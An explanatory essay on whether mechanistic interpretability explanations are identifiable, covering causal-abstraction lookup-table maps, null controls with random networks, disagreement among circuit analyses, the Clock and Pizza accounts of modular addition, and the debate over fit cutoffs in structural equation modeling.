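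These conditions are mild. The researchers proved that, ignoring rounding, transformers (the kind of network behind most language models) with random weights almost surely meet the condition on different inputs. The condition on outputs can fail in language models with large vocabularies, but earlier work suggests that it usually holds in practice. The network has to solve the task already because φ cannot correct a wrong answer. φ is invertible, so when nothing is swapped, φ⁻¹ undoes φ and the network gives its usual answer.

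The proof builds a lookup table into φ. Suppose φ sets every coordinate to a code number for the whole prompt. With three coordinates, replacing the first coordinate of prompt 17 with that of prompt 42 turns (17, 17, 17) into (42, 17, 17). No ordinary prompt produces this list, so φ⁻¹ can map it to any activation not already assigned to another list. If the algorithm predicts "December" after the swap, φ⁻¹ can return an activation from which the later layers answer "December". There are uncountably many such activations and only countably many lists, so an unassigned one always exists. The network then appears to follow the algorithm, but only because φ was constructed to make the answers match.

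Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that this is an extreme form of overfitting and that the theorem doesn't guarantee anyone could learn such a map from limited data, so they trained some. In their first task, hierarchical equality, a network receives two pairs of vectors and has to determine whether the vectors are equal in both pairs or in neither. A small trained network solved it almost perfectly. With linear maps, the accuracy for an algorithm that compares each pair separately dropped substantially in the third layer, which looks like evidence about where the network stores the results. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. In a network with random weights, the most complex map still exceeded 80 percent accuracy.

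They also used the Pythia language models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and prompts like "Anna and Ben found a coin. Ben gave it to", where the right answer is Anna. The algorithm's one variable recorded whether the giver was the person named first or second. Nonlinear maps reached 100 percent on untrained models of every size. The theorem does not cover this result, because those models cannot do the task. For the largest model, an eight-layer nonlinear map was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. Linear maps came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, roughly in line with the model's own performance.

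Some maps failed. On hierarchical equality, an algorithm that only copies the first vector stayed near 50 percent with all types of map. The researchers suspect that their nonlinear map was too small, since the activations did seem to contain the vector. On the name task, a map trained with one set of names did badly on prompts with other names. A map that had found the variable "first or second" should work for any names, so this failure suggests that the map memorized something about the particular names.

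### What a linear map assumes

Restricting φ to linear functions prevents it from acting as a lookup table. A rotation applies the same rule to every activation, so we cannot choose its output separately for each mixed list. High accuracy is then informative, because the test could have failed.

But restricting the search to linear maps assumes that the network keeps each variable in a flat subspace. If a network stored a variable in the length of its activation vector, regardless of direction, no rotation could isolate that variable in a few coordinates, and a linear search might suggest that the network didn't have it. Low accuracy with a linear map can therefore mean either that the network doesn't use the algorithm or that it encodes the variable nonlinearly. When linear and nonlinear maps both succeed but support different algorithms, the definition of causal abstraction gives no reason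 to trust the linear map over the nonlinear one.

Sutter and colleagues lean toward the linear map on the name task because its accuracy followed the model's performance, but they say they cannot justify this preference formally. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model, so the map may have learned part of the task itself. They recommend linear maps where there is independent reason to expect linear encoding. In other cases, researchers have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. Researchers who use probes faced the same trade-off for years and never agreed on how to make it.

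### Dead salmons and untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions whose activity appeared to predict the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem and recommends null controls, in which researchers repeat an analysis where they know the claimed structure is absent. The most obvious control is a network with random weights. Others include shuffled labels and partly trained versions of the same network.

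The paper's experiments show how much the choice of comparison matters. In one, linear probes classified film reviews as positive or negative from the activations of BERT, an older Google language model. At every layer, they did far better than guessing but not significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, did better than those on the random copies only in the middle layers.

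BERT may still encode sentiment and grammar, because the control measures only what training has added. The words of a review carry a lot of information about its tone, and much of that information survives a pass through random layers.

In the language model Pythia-160m, a probe could predict the latitude and longitude of places with an R-squared of about 0.45 from the token embeddings (the vectors the model looks up before any layer processes them). The trained layers raised R-squared slightly, while randomized layers lowered it to about 0.38 by the last layer. So training added some information about geography, but far less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

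The same control also helps with Sutter and colleagues' name task. The eight-layer map scores about the same on the trained and untrained models, so its success isn't evidence of what the trained model does. The linear map passes this control, which is a practical reason to take its results more seriously, but it doesn't prove that the model encodes the variable linearly.

### Thin evidence and redundant mechanisms

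A null control can't help researchers choose between two explanations if both fit the trained network better than they fit a random network. *Dead Salmons* distinguishes two reasons why several explanations may pass this control. Underspecification means the evidence is too limited to narrow down the range of explanations researchers allow, so some fit without describing anything in the network. Overdetermination means the network contains several mechanisms, each sufficient to produce the behavior.

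The paper illustrates overdetermination with a network that has one input X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. To test a circuit, set every node outside it to 0. An intervention on a node outside the circuit then has no effect on the circuit's prediction. The possible circuits predict these outputs:

| | X = 1, no intervention | X = 0, A set to 1 | X = 0, B set to 1 |
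|---|---|---|---|
| Actual network | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without interventions, three circuits fit perfectly: A alone, B alone, and A and B together. Choosing the smallest doesn't help, because A alone and B alone are the same size, and it also excludes the circuit that contains both real pathways. Setting A and B to 1 separately leaves only the circuit with both. Setting A to 1 when X is 0 is an interchange intervention, since it gives A the value it would have on the other input.

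Researchers can rule out the lookup table only by allowing fewer maps. More swaps between inputs would not exclude it, because the theorem covers all such swaps. But if the network contains redundant mechanisms, allowing fewer explanations may hide one of them, and researchers need further interventions to reveal it.

The division isn't exact. The XOR interpretations that differed only in the name of the output gate remained tied because the evidence was limited, and one more intervention would separate them. Choosing the right intervention is also much easier in a network with two internal nodes than in a language model, where some redundant pathways may operate only in certain contexts.

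### The true algorithm or a useful model

Whether the remaining rivals matter depends on what the explanation is for. On a realist view, there is a fact about which algorithm a network implements, and interpretability researchers are trying to discover it. Geiger and colleagues make this precise by counting an algorithm as a correct abstraction of the network if interventions on the algorithm's variables have the same effects as interventions on the corresponding parts of the network. Sutter and colleagues' result shows that almost every algorithm will qualify unless the realist also says which correspondences are acceptable.

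On a pragmatic view, an explanation is a simplified model that should answer chosen questions about the network. *Dead Salmons* takes this view and asks researchers to state three things: the questions and how much weight each has, the explanations they are willing to consider, and the measure D of how wrong an answer is. The best explanation e minimizes the average error over the questions q:

L(e) = average of D(network's answer to q, answer to q according to e)

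The task is identifiable if only one explanation has the lowest average error. Interchange intervention accuracy is a special case in which the questions are swaps, each answer is either right or wrong, and L is one minus the accuracy.

In the network with A and B, either small circuit is enough to predict the output, but anyone who wants to stop the behavior by deleting A also needs to know about B, because B will keep producing it. Language models can also compensate for deleted components, which researchers call the hydra effect. Rival explanations can therefore still cause problems under the pragmatic view, because they may lead to different decisions on a question that nobody considered at the start.

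Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe a system in terms of different basic quantities but predict the same experimental results. Physicists can use whichever is convenient. Rival accounts of a network can be treated the same way if they agree under every possible intervention, but many of the rivals in these studies agree only under the interventions that researchers have tried.

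A possible objection to the pragmatic view is that researchers might choose the questions that favor their preferred explanation. *Dead Salmons* accepts this possibility and requires them to declare their choice. Dropping questions cannot make a perfectly fitting explanation unique if it wasn't already, because every explanation that answered all the questions correctly will also answer the remaining ones correctly. The paper also argues that realists need identifiability at least as much as pragmatists do, because evidence that fits several algorithms cannot show which is the true one.

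Researchers often write as though the circuit they found were the only one. Méloux and colleagues collected phrases such as "discover the circuit" from published work, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists this leap from finding a circuit to claiming it is unique as one of the field's common gaps between evidence and claim. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) asks researchers to state the assumptions behind such a conclusion. For activation patching, these include that the chosen components account for all the causal pathways and that the patch doesn't activate a dormant one.

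### How analytic choices change a circuit

These questions matter in practice because the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document the systems' general logic. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (August 2026), Mahale tested whether competent analysts who studied the same model with the same software would submit compatible accounts.

Mahale tested GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, on predicting which of two people receives something. Mahale varied seven choices an analyst must make, including how to rank connections by importance, what to put in place of a deleted activation, and how to measure whether the circuit works. Every option came from published software, and Mahale registered the analysis plan in advance. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a usable circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short claim about whether it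 lay mainly in early, middle or late layers and whether it was sparse, moderate or widely distributed.

Two randomly chosen analyses gave different claims 73.2 percent of the time. The most common claim, a distributed circuit in early layers, came from 41.1 percent of analyses, and the next, a sparse circuit in late layers, from 28.5 percent. These two claims may be compatible, although Mahale considers them contradictory. The circuits ranged from 10 connections to 10,000, so a small circuit in the late layers could be part of a large one that lies mostly in the early layers.

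Differences in size also affect the finding that the median pair of circuits shared only 4 percent of their connections. A circuit of 10 connections that lies entirely inside one of 10,000 has an overlap of 0.1 percent by this measure. Mahale acknowledges the problem and provides a fairer comparison, which uses circuits of equal size and considers only whether the claim named early, middle or late layers. Even then, 27.1 percent of pairs disagreed, compared with 38.2 percent for random circuits of the same sizes. The real circuits therefore carry some information about where the behavior arises, but analysts would still disagree fairly often.

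Fixing the measure of whether a circuit works reduced the overall disagreement more than fixing any other single choice, but only from 73.2 to 59.4 percent. Part of this disagreement arises because the measures capture different things. "Sufficiency" is how much of the behavior a circuit preserves on its own, and "comprehensiveness" is how much the network loses without it. In the network with two redundant nodes, A alone is fully sufficient, yet removing it changes nothing. An analyst using sufficiency would therefore accept A as the circuit and an analyst using comprehensiveness would not, even if both measured correctly.

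Different circuits might also carry out the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found this when the input statistics changed but the task stayed the same. Mahale checked whether pairs of circuits got the same prompts right. They agreed on about 60 percent of prompts, almost exactly what chance would produce given how often each was right (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The circuits are therefore not interchangeable, but this is weaker evidence that they use different mechanisms, because two imperfect copies of one mechanism could also fail on different prompts.

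The exact percentages depend on which analyses produced a usable circuit. More than half did not, and the failures were uneven, so analyses using comprehensiveness made up a quarter of those planned but 52 percent of the results. The study also covers only one model and one task. Mahale had registered a repeat on Pythia-160m but had not yet run it.

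## Modular addition: are the Clock and Pizza accounts really rivals?

Circuits are hard to compare without an explicit description of what each one computes. For the small task of modular addition, researchers have written formulas for two mechanisms, the Clock and the Pizza, and have trained networks that supposedly use each one.

Modular addition wraps round like the hours on a clock face. With modulus 12, 10 + 3 = 1, because dividing 13 by 12 leaves a remainder of 1. A network for this task receives two whole numbers, a and b, and gives a score (a logit) to every candidate answer c. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) recounts a 2023 study by Nanda and colleagues of a small transformer that trained on only 30 percent of the possible pairs and eventually answered the rest perfectly. The mechanism they described is the Clock, and other researchers have since proposed a version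 of it for ordinary addition in language models.

Both accounts start from the same representation. The network looks up an embedding for each number, and the embeddings lie on circles. On one such circle, with modulus p, the number a sits at

E_a = (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p

The whole number k is the circle's frequency. With k = 1, consecutive numbers are neighbors, and with k = 5, each step of 1 moves five places around the circle. A trained network usually has several circles with different frequencies.

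### Multiplying or adding

The Clock multiplies the coordinates of the two embeddings:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

The result is the point on the circle at the angle for a + b. The Pizza, which Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, proposed as an alternative, averages the two embeddings instead:

(E_a + E_b)/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

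This midpoint lies inside the circle at half the angle for a + b, plus 180 degrees if the cosine factor is negative. Doubling the midpoint's angle gives the angle for a + b in either case, because twice 180 degrees is a full turn.

For 10 + 3 with modulus 12 and k = 1, ten is at 300 degrees, or (0.50, −0.87), and three is at 90 degrees, or (0, 1). The Clock computes 0.50 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87 and −0.87 × 0 + 0.50 × 1 = 0.50. The point (0.87, 0.50) is at 30 degrees, the position of 1. The Pizza's midpoint is (0.25, 0.07), which is at 15 degrees and only 0.26 from the center. Doubling that angle also gives 30 degrees.

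A network can do the doubling without multiplying anything, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t. An absolute value takes two ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. In the example, this approximation gives 27.4 degrees instead of 30, but the closest position is still that of 1. Trained networks use a more complicated version. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling only by running every possible input through that part of the network.

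The two mechanisms give candidate c these scores:

Clock: cos w(a + b − c)

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c)

Both scores are highest at the right answer, but the Pizza's also depends on how far apart the inputs are on the circle. For 10 + 3, the Clock's score is 1 for the right answer and 0.87 for the closest wrong answers, while the Pizza's scores are 0.26 and 0.22. The Pizza fails when the inputs are opposite each other. For both 10 + 4 and 9 + 3, the midpoint of the inputs is the center of the circle, so the Pizza cannot distinguish between the answers 2 and 0. With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but with modulus 59 the midpoint can still be as little as 2.7 percent of the radius from the center. Extra circles help because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

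### Two metrics and a dial for attention

Zhong and colleagues trained transformers on addition modulo 59 and examined two of them closely. Model B had ordinary attention, which can multiply because it computes weights from the inputs and uses them to scale the vectors it passes on. Model A had constant attention, which gives every position the same weight, so its attention layer could only add.

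"The Clock and the Pizza" introduces two metrics for telling the mechanisms apart. One, gradient symmetricity, is the average cosine similarity between the scores' responses to small changes in E_a and their responses to small changes in E_b. If a network uses only the sum of the embeddings, the two responses are identical. In the Clock, the effect of changing E_a depends on E_b, so the responses generally differ. Model A scored 99.37 percent and Model B 33.36 percent.

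Distance irrelevance measures how little the right answer's score depends on a − b. It is the average standard deviation of that score among input pairs with the same difference, divided by the standard deviation among all pairs. A value of 0 means the difference determines the score, and a value near 1 means the difference hardly matters. The value was 0.17 for Model A and 0.85 for Model B.

Zhong and colleagues also deleted some of the circles in each model. With one circle left, Model A got 32.8 percent of sums right and failed completely at particular values of a − b, while Model B's accuracy did not depend on a − b. With three circles left, Model A got 91.4 percent right and Model B got 100 percent.

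Finally, they compared both formulas with Model A's scores, one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance and the Clock formula about 75 percent. Because the formulas share a factor, the Clock formula would explain about 80 percent of the variance even in the scores of a perfect Pizza. The 75 percent is therefore no evidence that Model A is partly a Clock.

*The Clock and the Pizza* tests when each mechanism appears by varying an "attention rate" from 0 (constant attention) to 1 (ordinary attention). As the rate rose, networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza-like to Clock-like scores on the metrics, and wider networks switched at higher rates. This result covers only the networks whose embeddings formed circles, which were 34 percent of those with one layer and 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four. The other networks' embeddings formed lines and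 more complicated curves when plotted.

### The same disc in both networks

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, traced those odd shapes to the way the plots were made. Zhong and colleagues had plotted principal components from different frequencies against each other, so each plot combined coordinates from two different circles.

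McCracken and colleagues also argued that all these networks follow one broad strategy resembling the Chinese remainder theorem. The only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and of 10 when divided by 13 is 10. Similarly, each frequency in the network gives high scores to a set of answers, and the right answer is the one that scores highly on all the frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) gives a similar account of two-layer networks, in which a majority vote across the frequencies determines the answer. At this stage McCracken and colleagues still treated the Clock and the Pizza as different ways to carry out the strategy.

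Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), much the same team, then disputed even that difference in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*. They trained four types of network with modulus 59. Two used attention, one constant and one ordinary, as in the earlier work. The other two had no attention. "MLP-Add" adds the embeddings, and "MLP-Concat" places them side by side. For each neuron in the first layer after the embeddings are combined, the researchers tabulated the preactivation, which is the weighted sum the neuron computes before applying ReLU, for all 3,481 input pairs. They then found each neuron's main frequency f and analyzed all neurons with the same frequency as one group.

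Their theorem assumes "simple neurons", whose preactivations are the sum of one wave for each input:

N(a, b) = cos(θ_a + φ_L) + cos(θ_b + φ_R), where θ_a = 2πfa/59

The phases φ_L and φ_R determine which values of a and b activate the neuron most. The theorem also assumes that, across neurons, both phases follow the same distribution. If the two phases of each neuron are equal, so that both are φ, the sum becomes

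N(a, b) = (cos θ_a + cos θ_b) cos φ − (sin θ_a + sin θ_b) sin φ

Each neuron has its own φ, but the expressions in brackets are the same for the whole group. The group therefore carries only two numbers about each input pair, the coordinates of E_a + E_b. Over all pairs, these points fill a disc, as in the Pizza. If the two phases vary independently, the group carries four numbers, the coordinates of both embeddings. The points then form a torus, the doughnut-like surface that two independent angles trace out.

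The Clock's circle is not among the possibilities. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because assuming that neurons are simple already excludes the Clock. A simple neuron adds a term for a to a term for b, and the Clock needs their product. The case against the Clock therefore depends on whether real neurons are simple.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues ran PCA on one group of neurons from each of Models A and B, which Zhong and colleagues had released. In both models, the first two components explained more than 99 percent of the variance. In MLP-Concat, four components each explained about 25 percent, as expected for a torus. The shape of the plot is better evidence against the Clock than the 99 percent figure, because a circle also lies in a plane. If Model B computed the Clock's coordinates at this point, the 3,481 input pairs would land on 59 spots around a ring. Instead they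 filled a disc, and the plot looked almost identical to Model A's.

The researchers checked the phases in 703 networks of each type by recording which input pair activated each neuron most. For a neuron with equal phases, that pair should have a = b. The recorded pairs clustered around a = b in both attention types but not in MLP-Concat. The maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between distributions that is zero when they are identical, was about 0.03 between the two attention types and 0.17 to 0.20 between each of them and MLP-Concat.

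### What is left of the difference

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also recomputed the two original metrics, using all 205,379 combinations of a, b and c for gradient symmetricity instead of a random 100. MLP-Concat had low gradient symmetricity and high distance irrelevance, which Zhong and colleagues had taken to indicate a Clock. But MLP-Concat has no attention to do the multiplication, and its first layer forms a torus. The metrics can therefore provide evidence against a pure Pizza, but they can't show that a network is a Clock, because they were designed to separate two hypotheses and a network that fits a third can get the same scores.

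The metrics still separate the two attention types to some extent. Individual networks overlap, but the distributions were 0.775 apart for gradient symmetricity, which the researchers label a "very strong difference", and 0.208 apart for distance irrelevance. Their conclusion that the two types are "very close to each other under all metrics" is therefore too strong. They also infer from these metrics that neither type performs vector addition. This is hard to reconcile with the discs, although small differences between the phases might explain both findings.

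One known source of the difference is an extra term in some first-layer neurons of networks with ordinary attention. This term depends directly on a + b, like the terms that the Clock's multiplication produces. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe attention in these networks as a weak nonlinearity. The extra term doesn't seem to be needed for correct answers. When McCracken and colleagues replaced first-layer neurons with fitted simple neurons, the networks still got every sum right across a wide range of training settings. But a network's scores can change without changing its answers, so this test doesn't rule out an effect of the term on the metrics.

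When the deletion experiment left only one circle, Model A failed at particular values of a − b and Model B did not. Both models have the disc in the first layer, so the disc does not explain this difference by itself.

Some of the disagreement is about what the names refer to. Zhong and colleagues treated the pattern of scores, not the circuit that produces it, as the defining feature of the Pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues define both mechanisms by the geometry just after attention. Comparing the accounts at each point in the computation shows where they conflict:

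| Point in the computation | Clock | Pizza | Attention networks, as re-examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Two points on a circle | Two points on a circle | Two points on a circle |
| First-layer preactivations | Circle, at the angle of a + b | Disc of midpoints | Disc, with traces of a + b terms under ordinary attention |
| Scores | Depend only on a + b − c | Also shrink as the inputs move apart | Ring with some thickness |

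The two embeddings together form a torus, and the Clock's formula is the exact map from that torus to the circle of answers. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues suggest that all four types of network approximate this map through different intermediate shapes. On this view, the Clock describes the overall computation from embeddings to scores, and the Pizza describes an intermediate step. Two geometric accounts of a network can therefore look like rivals when they describe the same computation at different points.

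The accounts do conflict about the first layer, where the evidence favors the Pizza account for both attention types. This conflict limits the claim in *The Geometry and Topology of Modular Addition Representations*, a workshop abstract by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, that Clock and Pizza circuits are "equivalent representations". The networks called Clock and Pizza have similar first layers, but the original formulas are not equivalent, because the Clock formula gives a circle, which has a hole, and the Pizza formula gives a filled disc.

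Some papers still use the older description. *The Discrete-Log Clock*, published in June 2026, cites the Clock and the Pizza as separate solutions and also cites the work that unifies them. *Leaving the Cave*, from October, says that the standard network uses the Clock.

### When two accounts count as the same

Sun and Toneva (2026) make the question more precise in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* by defining two interpretations as equivalent if all their implementations are equivalent. If one interpretation correctly describes a network, the other must too. An interpretation here includes a choice of variables, which sets how much detail it covers.

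If the variables include the vector that reaches the first layer of neurons, the Clock and Pizza accounts are not equivalent. Someone could build a network by hand that multiplies the coordinates exactly at that point, and it would implement the Clock but not the Pizza. If the only variables are the angles of the inputs and the angle of the answer, the accounts are the same at this level, because every network that implements one also implements the other, except on pairs whose midpoint is too close to the center.

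Sun and Toneva prove that the choice of level is unavoidable. If two networks give the same outputs on a task, they always share an interpretation at some level, because one can treat each network as a single step from input to output. Unless the level is fixed, then, any two networks that give the same answers count as running the same algorithm. At the opposite extreme, an interpretation that specifies every weight fits only one network.

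Sun and Toneva also propose a way to estimate equivalence without interpreting either network. The researcher makes variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect its behavior, and measures how well a linear map can turn one set of activations into another. Two networks count as equivalent if a network's variants resemble it no more closely than the other network does. They tested this on 600 networks built to implement six known algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. On a scale where 1 means indistinguishable, the four sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the two counting algorithms.

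They did not try modular addition, but a linear comparison would separate the two formulas at the first layer. Over all input pairs, the Pizza's disc coordinates have zero correlation with the Clock's circle coordinates, so the best linear map between them predicts no better than the average. The disc is more closely related to the torus. Adding the torus's coordinates in pairs gives the disc exactly, but a linear map from the disc recovers only half the variance of the torus, because swapping the inputs leaves the sum unchanged. MLP-Concat therefore differs from the attention networks at this layer, even if all of them approximate the same map from inputs to answers.

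On the pragmatic view, the right level depends on the account's purpose. To predict which sums a network will get wrong after someone deletes a circle, a researcher needs to know how the network combines the two inputs and why Models A and B failed differently despite having the same disc.

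## The dispute over fit cutoffs in structural equation modeling

Zhong and colleagues could compare how well two formulas fit the same network. A researcher with only one formula cannot do this and may look for a fixed standard of fit instead. Users of structural equation models adopted such standards, and methodologists have argued about them for decades.

### A model that passes and fails

Suppose 501 people answer 11 questions, so the observed covariance matrix S has 66 distinct entries. A model with three correlated factors and 26 free parameters has 40 degrees of freedom. The software chooses the parameters that minimize a measure of the gap between S and the implied matrix Σ:

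F = ln|Σ| − ln|S| + tr(SΣ⁻¹) − p

Here p is the number of questions, the vertical bars stand for determinants, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. F is zero when the two matrices match. Jöreskog (1978), in *Structural Analysis of Covariance and Correlation Matrices*, computes chi-square by multiplying the minimum of F by N − 1, where N is the number of people. If the model is exactly right, the sample is large and the answers are normally distributed, chi-square has an average of 40, equal to its degrees of freedom, and exceeds 55.8 in 5 percent of samples.

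Suppose the test statistic is 90. A correct model would produce a value that high about once in 100,000 samples, so the test rejects this model.

Fit indices measure how large the misfit is. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) takes the excess of chi-square over its degrees of freedom and divides it by the sample size and the degrees of freedom:

RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1))] = √[50 / (40 × 500)] = 0.05

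The comparative fit index (CFI) divides the same excess by the excess of a baseline model, usually one in which none of the questions are correlated. If the baseline's chi-square is 1,055 on 55 degrees of freedom, then

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²_baseline − df_baseline) = 1 − 50/1,000 = 0.95

Both indices treat a negative excess as zero. The standardized root mean square residual (SRMR) uses the correlations directly. With r for an observed correlation and r̂ for the one that the model implies,

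SRMR = √[average of (r − r̂)² over all 66 entries]

If the model reproduces the variances but misses each of the 55 correlations by 0.05, the SRMR is 0.046. It is also 0.046 if the model misses one correlation by 0.37 and gets all the others exactly right. A researcher whose theory depends on that one correlation would not notice the problem from the SRMR. More generally, Meyer (2025) points out in *Characterizing Unsystematic Dispersion of Misfit in Structural Equation Models* that indices of overall fit cannot guarantee that a model's individual hypotheses are valid.

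By the usual cutoffs, a model fits well if its RMSEA is below 0.06, its CFI is at least 0.95 and its SRMR is below 0.08. This model meets all three, although the test of exact fit rejects it.

A model can also miss a cutoff by chance. Kenny (2024), in *Measuring Model Fit*, gives an example with 70 people and a chi-square of 2.098 on 1 degree of freedom. The test does not reject the model, but the RMSEA is 0.126, worse than even the lenient cutoff of 0.10 that some researchers use. Chance alone can produce a large RMSEA when a model has so few degrees of freedom, and Kenny recommends not computing it for such models.

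In the survey, the test and the indices disagree because of the sample size. F₀ is the misfit that would remain if the researcher surveyed the whole population. Chi-square averages roughly df + (N − 1)F₀, where N is the sample size. With 40 degrees of freedom and F₀ at 0.1, the average is 50 for 101 people, 90 for 501 and 540 for 5,001. The same flawed model will usually pass the test in the smallest sample and fail it in the largest, although its population RMSEA, √(F₀/df), is 0.05 in all three cases.

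### Where the cutoffs came from

The usual cutoffs come from simulations that Hu and Bentler published in 1999. They chose models to treat as true, drew artificial samples from them, and fitted correct and incorrect models to those samples to see which index values separated the two. *What are the weaknesses of the current approaches to evaluate model fit?*, a chapter of an online guide, reports that their paper had been cited more than 96,000 times by 2022.

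According to *What are the weaknesses of the current approaches to evaluate model fit?*, Hu and Bentler varied the sample size, the distribution of the data and the errors in the models. The errors were either a missing covariance between factors or a missing cross-loading (an effect of a second factor on a question). But every true model had three factors, 15 questions and loadings between 0.7 and 0.8. Later studies showed that the cutoffs do not work reliably for models with one factor, weaker loadings or a different number of questions.

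Marsh, Hau and Wen objected to the reasoning behind the simulations as well as their range. In *In search of golden rules* (2004), they noted that many of the models Hu and Bentler had built to be wrong passed the new cutoffs. Rejecting such a model would be a mistake under those cutoffs, yet Hu and Bentler counted it as a success. This led to the odd result that larger samples made wrong models harder to reject.

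The survey model is wrong, but its population RMSEA is 0.05, which is below the cutoff of 0.06. The estimated RMSEA exceeds 0.06 in about a third of samples of 101 people but in almost no samples of 5,001, because estimates from larger samples tend to be closer to 0.05. More data therefore makes the researcher more likely to accept the wrong model.

Marsh, Hau and Wen found that all the indices worked better for comparing nested models than for judging a single model. They also noted that later users had mostly overlooked Hu and Bentler's cautions about using the indices. In *Structural Equation Model Testing*, Wen, Hau and Marsh (2004) proposed returning to the chi-square test with an extremely low significance level. The test would then reject fewer models, but it would still reject the survey model even at a level of 0.0001.

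Fit indices respond to more than the errors in a model, and changing the cutoff does not fix this. Yuan (2005) found that the relationship between common fit indices and the amount of misfit varied substantially with study conditions. The same RMSEA can therefore reflect different amounts of error in two studies.

### Exact or approximate fit

Jöreskog already doubted the exact test in 1978. He wrote that most models in empirical work are not very realistic, so the test would reject any of them given a large enough sample. He preferred to treat a model as an approximation and ask whether adding parameters reduced chi-square by much more than it reduced the degrees of freedom. Saris and Satorra's *Can Fit Indices be used to evaluate Structural Equation Models?* lists this as one of the reasons for fit indices, along with the test's sensitivity to sample size and to violations of its assumptions.

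The dispute peaked in a 2007 special issue of *Personality and Individual Differences*. In *Structural equation modelling*, Barrett (2007) argued that the chi-square test was the only real test of fit, and he recommended banning approximate indices from papers as evidence that a model was acceptable. He accepted that in large samples the test could reject a model over discrepancies that did not matter to the theory, so he proposed comparing models by how accurately they predict theoretically relevant outcomes. If no such outcome existed, he saw no scientifically worthwhile difference between the models.

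In *Testing! testing! one, two, three*, Hayduk, Cummings and colleagues (2007) also wanted researchers to take the chi-square test more seriously, but they considered Barrett's recommendations flawed. They thought a model that fails was worth publishing because it can discredit a theory. In *Understanding the limitations of global fit assessment in structural equation modeling*, Steiger (2007) defended a role for the fit indices. Steiger, who helped develop the RMSEA, shared Barrett's concern that researchers used them to justify weak models, but called the proposed ban "unnecessarily regressive" and predicted that people would ignore it.

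In *Evaluating Model Fit of Measurement Models in Confirmatory Factor Analysis*, Goretzko, Siemund and Sterner (2023) examined 1,011 models from 221 studies published in one assessment journal between 2015 and 2020. The studies reported the CFI for 998 of the models and the RMSEA for 975.

Hayduk returned to the argument in 2014, in *Shame for disrespecting evidence*, replying that nobody can know that untried models will fail. The reply answers a common defense of approximate fit, which holds that every model is false and so will fail if the sample is large enough. A large sample doesn't make failure inevitable either, because chi-square grows with the sample only when the model is wrong. If F₀ is zero, chi-square averages 40 in the survey example whether there are 500 people or 500,000.

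The error may be minor, though. Hayduk acknowledges that a large sample is more likely to mix people whose answers have different causes, and he considers it a real error to apply one model to all of them. Defenders of approximate fit could agree and still find the model useful. On this point the two sides disagree mainly about how much error a researcher should tolerate.

Hayduk's other argument, which is harder to answer, is that a small misfit doesn't have to mean a small error, as the defense of approximate fit assumes. A model that reverses a causal chain, like the one from exercise to sleep, can be wrong about every cause and still fit perfectly. A slight change to that model would produce a slight misfit, and it would then look like a good approximation on a fit index. The statistician George Box, often quoted for saying that all models are wrong, also warned scientists to look for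 what is importantly wrong, which can't be identified from the size of the misfit.

The exact test has the same limitation, because the reversed model passes it too. A significant chi-square is still a reason to examine which correlations the model fails to reproduce.

The exact test is even less useful as a pass mark for neural networks, because a researcher can run enough prompts to make random variation in the averages tiny, limited only by the computing budget. The average activations for the seven days of the week will almost certainly not lie on a perfect circle, and with enough prompts a test would detect the difference. Rejecting the perfect circle would not show whether the network uses an approximate one. The departures may still be informative, and interpretability researchers, unlike psychologists, can investigate them by changing the activation in the direction of a departure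 and seeing whether the output responds.

### How poor measurement can improve the fit

A questionnaire that measures its factors badly can make a wrong model appear to fit better. The guide calls this the "reliability paradox" and cites studies by Hancock and Mueller in 2011 and by McNeish, An and Hancock in 2018.

Suppose two factors, such as anxiety and depression, correlate at 0.5, and five questions measure each one. A researcher fits a model with 35 degrees of freedom that wrongly sets the correlation between the factors to zero. If every question has a loading of λ on its factor, two questions about different factors correlate at 0.5λ², but the model predicts zero. With loadings of 0.9, the model underestimates these correlations by 0.41, but with loadings of 0.4, it underestimates them by only 0.08.

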